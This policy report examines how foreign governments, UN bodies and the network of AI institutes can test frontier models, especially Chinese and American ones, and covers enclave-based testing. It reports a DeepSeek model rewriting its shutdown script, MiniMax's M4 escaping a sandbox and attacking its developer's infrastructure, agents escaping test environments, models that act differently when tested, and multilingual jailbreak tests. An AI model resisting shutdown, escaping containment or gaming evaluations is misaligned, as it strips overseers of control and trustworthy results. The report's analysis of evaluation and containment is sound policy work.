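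Bias in CAISI's choice of tests does not make its hijacking and jailbreak results for DeepSeek's models wrong. A laboratory in Shanghai can check those results by downloading the same weights, but nobody outside the United States could check CAISI's tests of an unreleased Claude in that way.

American politics could also reduce what CAISI publishes. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing evaluation reports while they implemented that month's executive order. NIST's finding about Zhipu suggests the pause either ended or had exceptions.

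### What Chinese companies publish about their own tests

Foreign testing of Chinese models matters more because their developers publish so few safety results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine models, or about 1%, the result was available at or before launch.

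The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 44 had some disclosure, but for 13 of those the researchers could not tie any result to the model.

The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. They probably ran some, since Chinese regulators require security assessments of many public AI services. The count also weights every release equally, but developers often publish several sizes and updates of one model, and users may learn a good deal about the smaller versions from a thorough test of the largest. The count starts in 2021, when hardly any company anywhere published such results.

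There is no similar count for American developers, so we can't tell from the 3.6% figure how much worse Chinese companies are. The figure also measures publication, and a company that publishes nothing could still let an evaluator in. Even so, only nine of 857 models had a result at launch, so a foreign government deciding whether its agencies should use a new Chinese model has almost always had to test it first or take a risk.

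### What Chinese law requires and what it could block

Chinese developers are used to showing their models to their own government. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the main clearance system for generative AI. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. If officials inspect the service, the company must explain where its training data came from, how it was labelled and how the algorithm works, and provide technical help. UK AISI and CAISI get such information only if a company agrees.

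The assessments focus on whether a service produces illegal or politically unacceptable content, so a foreign government can learn little from a passing result about whether the model can break into a network. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance in September 2025 that covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. But Asia Society finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate such risks.

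No Chinese law seems to deal specifically with showing an unreleased model to a foreign evaluator. Several general laws could get in the way:

- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. UK AISI is neither, but a Chinese company could argue that the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, is a law enforcement body.
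- Rules on software vulnerabilities, also from 2021, forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations, except the product's maker. A hacking test can produce exactly such details if the model finds a new flaw in real software.
- Export controls require a licence for some AI technologies. As in the United States, handing over weights is more likely to need one than answering queries.
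- The counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests". A company's lawyers could not easily tell whether the design of a safety filter falls under that description.

A cautious Chinese company would ask officials before sharing anything, but it would struggle to know which ones to ask. The CAC controls clearance, the commerce ministry handles export controls, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, can step in when strategic technology is involved. Asia Society notes that in Chinese policymaking, many institutions can claim a role in a question that none of them is clearly responsible for. Any of these agencies could probably stop a foreign test, but it is unclear which has the authority to approve one.

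Chinese officials may also become stricter. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. Such a restriction would presumably apply to evaluators as well as customers unless officials made an exception.

### Chinese developers start holding models back

Until recently, foreign testers could ignore most of these obstacles because the leading Chinese companies usually published their models' weights. In late 2026 some of those companies became more selective about publishing them.

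One reason to be selective is that a model can behave much worse once it leaves the developer's servers. In late November, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model did this 40% of the time without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% of the time with its filters on. Users who download the weights get the model without the guardrails. The article does not give the number of trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small.

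On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company will now approve a model separately for its own online service and for release as open weights, so it may offer a model online but not release the weights. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will remove the model's external guardrails and test it again for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it will compare the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with leading closed models.

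| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Further conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risks, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
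| L3 | At or above the level of leading closed models | Proof of a documented safety margin below critical thresholds, approval by the ethics committee |

The comparison with other open models makes some sense, since releasing a model that is worse at hacking than those criminals can already download does little extra harm. But DeepSeek's standard then loosens whenever a competitor publishes something more dangerous. If several companies adopted the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

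DeepSeek makes the decisions internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, and the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. ChinaTechNews describes no role for foreign evaluators. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a model rated L3 had an adequate margin.

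MiniMax has gone further with M4, its new flagship model. Ma reports that the company restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". M4's behavior in MiniMax's own tests may explain the restrictions. The model broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks and found serious new flaws in widely used software. It also escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure.

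UK AISI or CAISI would most want to measure those abilities, but foreign institutes are not on the list. It is unclear whether the Chinese institutions will evaluate M4 or only use it. Anthropic had made a similar choice three months earlier, when it released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations.

Delaying or withholding weights improves safety, because criminals cannot strip the safeguards from a model they cannot download. But it also takes away most of foreign testers' independence. They can only query the public service, where the company can read every prompt, so CAISI would be very unlikely to send its classified hacking tests to a server in China.

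Evaluators would need the developer's consent for deeper access, as they do with Claude or GPT. Whether a Chinese company would consent has mattered little so far, but it will matter much more if the strongest Chinese models stay on Chinese servers.

### American terms of use and Chinese evaluators

American companies already exclude most Chinese users from even their public models. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, and in July 2024 it began blocking API access from unsupported places. Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

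These terms govern access to use the models, and a developer could make an exception for an evaluator by contract, though none is known to have done so. Anthropic's ownership rule is aimed at businesses, but Chinese universities and state laboratories are still excluded because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. This is the clearest evidence of an American company's attitude towards Chinese evaluators, though the paper does not specify whether the think tank wanted to evaluate the model or use it to fix software. The paper adds that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese organisations.

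Anthropic's own terms already excluded Chinese organisations, so it probably did not need the US government to tell it to refuse. US officials would almost certainly have objected if it had agreed. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to American models could help Chinese institutions defend their networks. But they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington, and they want to keep it off the agenda of US-China talks.

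The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, so a lack of Chinese expertise does not explain the refusals. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to what his company had found. In 2025 the laboratory published risk tests of both American and Chinese models, so Chinese researchers can evidently access some public American models despite the bans.

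The bans may affect honest researchers more than dishonest ones. A company that wants to distill Claude can open fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic has accused several of doing, but a safety researcher who plans to publish has to explain how they got their results.

Under its new policy, DeepSeek has to compare a model with leading closed models, most of which are American, to decide whether it belongs in the top tier. If DeepSeek obeys Anthropic's terms, it cannot run its own tests on Claude, so it must rely on scores that others publish. Those scores may come from different tests or from versions with different safeguards. American companies have good reasons to restrict DeepSeek's access, but doing so may lead DeepSeek to misjudge how dangerous its own model is before it publishes the weights.

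It is also unclear which Chinese body an American company would deal with. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in February 2025, is a network and does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The US government put the Beijing academy on its Entity List in 2025, so an American company would need a licence to send it controlled technology.

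### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep models away from "nonstate actors". Before the leaders' next meeting, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything.

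American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September, alongside trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive but gave few details. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024.

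After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a formal dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term for the subject, "super intelligence". The US promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China said it would take place in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements.

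The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company's servers. But it would be for reporting failures that had already happened. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and talked about AI.

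Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks but mentions no session of the dialogue. Bessent's main news about AI afterwards was that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

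The governments could count either the technical conversations or the summit as the exchange they had promised. If they held a separate session of the new dialogue in November, they have not publicised it. The leaders should have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of the agreements announced in May, September or November gives either country's evaluators access to the other's models. Bessent came closest to the subject on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under such an exchange, each country would still test its own models.

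The political climate makes anything more ambitious unlikely for now. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. China is willing to continue the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

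### Sharing tests instead of models

Several American experts want the two countries to exchange testing methods without giving each other access to their models. MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings between technical specialists from both governments, who would explain how they test for cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and dangerous errors. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what it learned. Singer suggests starting with how to organise red-teaming. He would bar participants from sharing the prompts they use to draw out sensitive information, or the specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that they feed into models.

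Containment looks like a good first topic, since both OpenAI's agents and MiniMax's M4 have escaped from test environments. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asked how to build sandboxes that constrain these models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also proposed discussing how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. An engineer can explain how to isolate a test network without revealing much about how their company trained its model.

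Other methods are harder to share safely. A good test of hacking ability contains realistic hacking problems that a developer can also use to train a model to hack. Asia Society therefore thinks the risks from biological and nuclear weapons may be an easier place to start than cyberattacks, because neither government wants terrorists or other countries to get these weapons. But much of the best American work on nuclear risks is secret. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment since 2024, and it could tell Chinese officials very little about how it does this.

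Chinese researchers raise a different objection, that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself. They are right that shared methods cannot show whether the other side is telling the truth. If MiniMax reported that its restricted version of M4 had passed a test designed with American help, CAISI would have no way to check. Officials in Washington, however, tend to hear the researchers' argument as a demand for American technology. Shared methods are still worth having because they can help a developer that honestly wants to find the dangers in its own model.

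Some experts consider the exchange of methods too modest. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements on AI safety that would somewhat constrain Chinese development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Triolo has suggested that the governments agree on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is suitable yet, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. His doubts are a reason to begin with testing methods, because the two governments cannot sensibly limit how well a model hacks until they agree on how to measure it.

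Even a modest exchange depends on who takes part. The 2024 Geneva talks went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Asia Society expects similar trouble because the people who understand the tests in both countries lack the authority to commit their governments. CAISI knows how to evaluate a frontier model but cannot decide whether a company releases it, and China has no single equivalent agency.

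The two countries could already compare their measurements without any company's consent. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download the same DeepSeek model, run an agreed test on it and exchange scores. If the scores differed widely, each side would know not to take the other's reports at face value. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested a similarly limited approach to sharing information about AI incidents, starting with what is already public. But testing an old open-weight model reveals less about the newest ones, and such comparisons will become less useful if Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their best models.

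## United Nations bodies and the international network of AI institutes

The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025, but the panel studies what others have published. There is no public record of a developer offering it a model, or of the panel asking for one. A separate network of national AI institutes, which China has not joined, tests models jointly. So far it seems to have tested only models that anyone could download or query.

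### What the UN panel may do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It writes one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can publish shorter thematic briefs in between.

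The panel must also keep to non-military matters. A testing body would find that limit hard to apply, because a model that can hack a bank can probably hack a defence ministry too.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two members are American, two are Chinese, one is Russian, and one is Iranian.

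The resolution does not give the panel a laboratory or the power to demand models or documents from companies, though it does not forbid the panel from asking for them. Members may consult outside experts informally, so a developer could brief them or send them an unpublished test report. Running new tests would be harder to reconcile with the panel's mandate to synthesise existing research, and a government that disliked the panel could object. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at its session that begins in September 2027, which is the first scheduled chance to give the panel a testing role.

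While governments were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an industry advisory council, including large developers, to keep the new panel informed about emerging risks. The final resolution did not create the council, so companies have no formal channel to the panel.

A developer that wanted to share something confidential would also have few rules to rely on. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

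A developer might also have no case if a member put one of its trade secrets in a draft report. Members are UN experts on mission, and the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities bars lawsuits over what such experts say or write in the course of their mission, unless the UN waives their immunity.

### What the panel's findings rest on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. The members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report describes no tests by the panel itself. Its 386 references include benchmark scores collected by the research group Epoch AI, METR's work on the length of tasks that models can complete, and developers' own documents, such as Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview.

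Published sources are enough to support some findings. For example, the panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and anyone can trace those figures to their source. But the panel cannot tell whether a developer left an embarrassing result out of a published document.

The members acknowledge this problem, writing that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share" and that without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. They also note that some methods for detecting dishonesty need a model's internal activations, so outsiders can check those methods on closed models only if "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access". These points support opening models to evaluators, but the panel does not propose itself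 as one.

Relying on published research also makes the panel slow. Its chart of benchmark scores ends in spring 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Annual reports are fast compared with those of the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years over each assessment. But the UN's AI panel will often describe models that developers have already replaced, whereas UK AISI can warn a government about a model before its release.

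Thematic briefs are quicker, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they get less scientific scrutiny. The second brief, on building AI capacity, came out on 22 November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can adapt open-weight models to local needs or build narrower systems. A country that follows this advice can test its system without the original developer's permission. The panel still wanted effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

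### The conflict-of-interest dispute

During the negotiations, governments disagreed about their own influence over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts this is achievable, because four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. A developer would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to a competitor's employees, even if they promised to act independently.

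In September 2026 the dispute turned to the panel's funding. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts, but it encourages private companies and foundations to fund the panel, provided the contributions are public. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation.

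Ties to a company's financial backers harm trust in the panel, but they do not show that anyone altered a finding. A panel that wanted to please OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have written that society depends on developers' goodwill for its safety. The harm to trust would be greater if the panel handled models. Google or DeepSeek might reasonably ask whether a body linked to their competitors' backers would treat all companies alike, and governments that already suspect Silicon Valley's influence would discount a favourable result for an American model.

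### American opposition and Chinese support

The US government objects to the panel's existence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, joined only by Paraguay, and lost 117 to 2. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

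American policy was different under President Biden, and in March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. China led another that July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and the panel's founding resolution refers to both.

The Trump administration's position does not legally stop an American company from briefing the panel, but a company that gave the panel a model would strengthen a body its own government had voted against. Officials have also shown that they can intervene. The June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's models would have shut out nearly the whole panel, because 38 of its 40 members come from outside the United States.

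China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese statements on AI governance stress equal access to the technology and help for poorer countries. No such statement is known to offer UN testers an unreleased Chinese model, and China's support for a UN panel that cannot demand one places little burden on Chinese developers.

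Governments separated general declarations on AI from agreements on testing as early as the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Out-Law News reported that China was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Virgin Radio Dubai reported that China was absent on the second day and did not sign the agreement on testing. This is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said beforehand that China might not join sessions meant for like-minded countries.

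### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. According to GDN Online, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was not intended to produce a treaty.

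On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General ends in December, called on states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include, among other things, common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year.

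Guterres's proposal does not specify who would evaluate the models or whether a developer could refuse. The summit's Call to Action mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Technology companies were among the more than 250 delegates, but none is reported to have promised a UN body access to a model.

Guterres made a more specific request in his proposed AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, any system that children can access would need "child-specific safety testing and independent oversight" before a company deployed it, according to a speech published by the United Nations. This comes close to asking for pre-deployment evaluation, but it covers only harms to children and does not specify an overseer.

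Guterres also wanted countries to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit. Developers can agree to such checks much more easily than to sharing an unreleased model. The UN panel gives the example of a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that told patients they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. A health ministry looking for errors like this should test the public version, because that is what patients and nurses will use.

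Some leaders at Bridgetown wanted to use their countries' markets as leverage. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The EU's market is large enough for it to impose such conditions. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer would lose almost nothing by refusing its terms, unless many small countries asked for the same thing together.

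*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, which is probably the same appeal. The appeal does not bind any company, and a testing requirement would do little about American models without American support.

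### The network's joint tests

The national institutes have already tested models together. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year.

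The network has no power over developers. In its joint exercises, several institutes run agreed tests and compare their methods and results. Three of these exercises are well documented:

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, several languages | Open weights |
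| February 2025 (results in June) | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm | Open weights |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking | Open weights and, for the closed models, probably a public API |

The first exercise was a pilot for later ones. Running the same tests on the same model helps institutes learn how much their scores depend on their methods. Without that knowledge, a government can't tell whether two institutes disagree about a model or merely set up the test differently.

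The second exercise used Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers tried to get the models to help with violent and non-violent crime, privacy breaches and intellectual property infringement, and also tried jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers checked the AI model that graded the answers against human reviewers, and found that its reliability also varied with both.

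If the testers divided the 6,000 prompts evenly, each language had about 120 for each kind of harm. With 120 prompts, a measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. The exercise provides stronger evidence that institutes need careful translations and human graders than it does for any ranking of languages.

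The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. They took their tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous the models were.

The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. Its absence matters more than any other member's would, because most frontier developers are American. An institute in Nairobi or Tokyo that wanted to evaluate an unreleased Claude model would need Anthropic to consent and probably at least need the US government not to object, and CAISI would be the obvious way for the network to approach both.

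### Whether anyone has needed a developer's consent

Judging by these exercises, the institutes have not yet needed a developer's special consent for multilateral testing. Meta, Mistral and Google had already published the weights of the models in the first two, so the institutes only had to accept the licences. Testing the closed models in the third presumably required only a customer account. The only published joint tests that did need consent were those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and they involved only the British and American institutes.

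As far as outsiders can tell, developers have therefore neither accepted nor refused a request from the whole network. The institutes had good reason to start with open-weight models, because each institute could run an identical copy, whereas a company may change a closed model during an exercise.

A joint test of an unreleased model could suit developers, because it might spare a company nine others and so address Meta's 2024 complaint about separate demands from every jurisdiction. But if every institute had access to the model, the developer would have to trust the least secure of them. It would probably prefer that one institute run the test and the rest receive a report.

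### Whether rivals' membership rules out access

A UN testing body would face a stronger objection, because it would answer to rival states as well as allies. A state could press the testers for details or place its own people among them, and the developer's home government could forbid the test even if the developer agreed to it. This argument implies that a body that includes every country will never get access to a sensitive model.

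One reply is that member states need not see what the testers see. A small technical staff could work for the international body under individual secrecy agreements and give governments only a short conclusion. The EU's AI Office partly works this way. It serves 27 member states, but its officials have their own duty to protect companies' secrets. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, though the panel has no testing staff.

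The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons shows that rival states can accept such an arrangement. Its members include China, Russia and Iran, yet its inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. The US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty on the condition that no sample would leave the country for analysis. A roughly similar rule for AI would let testers query a model but not copy it.

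The comparison has limits. The treaty requires its members to admit inspectors, and no such treaty exists for AI. A chemical inspector might memorise part of a production process, but a tester could use a model without safeguards to start a cyberattack the same day. The treaty also exempts the organisation from liability if its staff break confidentiality, so under similar terms a developer could not claim compensation from the body that leaked its secrets.

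Secrecy agreements can also fail. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A Chinese developer would have good reason to worry about similar spying if a UN team asked for access to its best model.

A separate staff would therefore answer part of the objection by making it harder for member states to read a developer's files. The home government would still have its veto, and the American government currently opposes even a panel that only reads published research. A UN team could start by testing released models, as the national institutes did, and build a record of competence and discretion. That would take time, since even UK AISI needed about a year to reach its first confirmed pre-release test.

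## Arrangements that let outsiders test without taking the model

A developer would have less reason to refuse a UN team, or any other evaluator it does not fully trust, if the evaluator could test a model without being able to copy it. Developers and evaluators can arrange this in several ways, but many of the proposals protect only the developer's secrets, not the evaluator's.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. For instance, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards. The developer may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the test.

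Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because the questions could end up in a developer's training data, even by accident, and because questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

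Ordinary testing through an API doesn't protect the evaluator's questions, which reach the developer's servers in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator cannot check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

### Testing on the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator tests the model on the company's own servers, so the weights never leave them. The company vets the evaluator's staff, has them sign secrecy agreements and gives them temporary accounts. They bring their questions, run the test and leave with scores and notes, which the company may inspect first.

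Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use for such visits, including escorts, supervised rooms for reading documents, a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices, and records of which files each visitor opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team. They also suggest that an AI could summarise documents too sensitive to show to any outsider. If the company supplied that AI, though, the evaluator would again have to trust the company.

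On-site work suits evaluators who want to read internal documents or question engineers, and it lets the company help them. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that such help has value but think deeper access could give evaluators much of the same benefit while preserving their independence.

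The main weakness of these arrangements is that the company owns the computers, so it can record every question, and the evaluator cannot be sure which version of the model is answering. Foreign evaluators also face a legal problem because, under the deemed-export rule, an American export control would still apply to a British or Kenyan tester in San Francisco.

Testing on a locked computer with no internet connection can keep the evaluator's questions off the developer's ordinary servers. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and neither can remove anything without the other's consent. The evaluator has to worry about tampering if the computer is in the developer's building, while putting it in the evaluator's building means the developer hands over its weights. American developers might accept handing them over to one of their own government's classified facilities,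 but a foreign government's facility would be much harder for them to accept, and the US government would have strong legal grounds to stop them from shipping the computer there.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The developer sends in its weights and the evaluator its questions. The model answers inside the enclave, and only the results both sides have agreed to release come out.

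Before sending anything, each side needs evidence that the computer really is an enclave and that its software will not leak. Attestation supplies this evidence. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
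2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The developer and the evaluator each send the enclave a fresh random number. It returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, either side can rebuild it and work out the correct hash for itself.
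5. If everything matches, each side sends its material over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

Matching hashes prove only that the enclave is running particular software. Someone still has to check that this software does not send the questions to the developer, which is difficult when parts of it are trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out its sensitive lines of code. A program would then confirm that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

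Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker. The pilots so far have used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. A British institute would probably accept that, but a Chinese one would have to believe that the US government had not pressed those companies for their keys. A Chinese developer that let CAISI test its model this way would have the same worry.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

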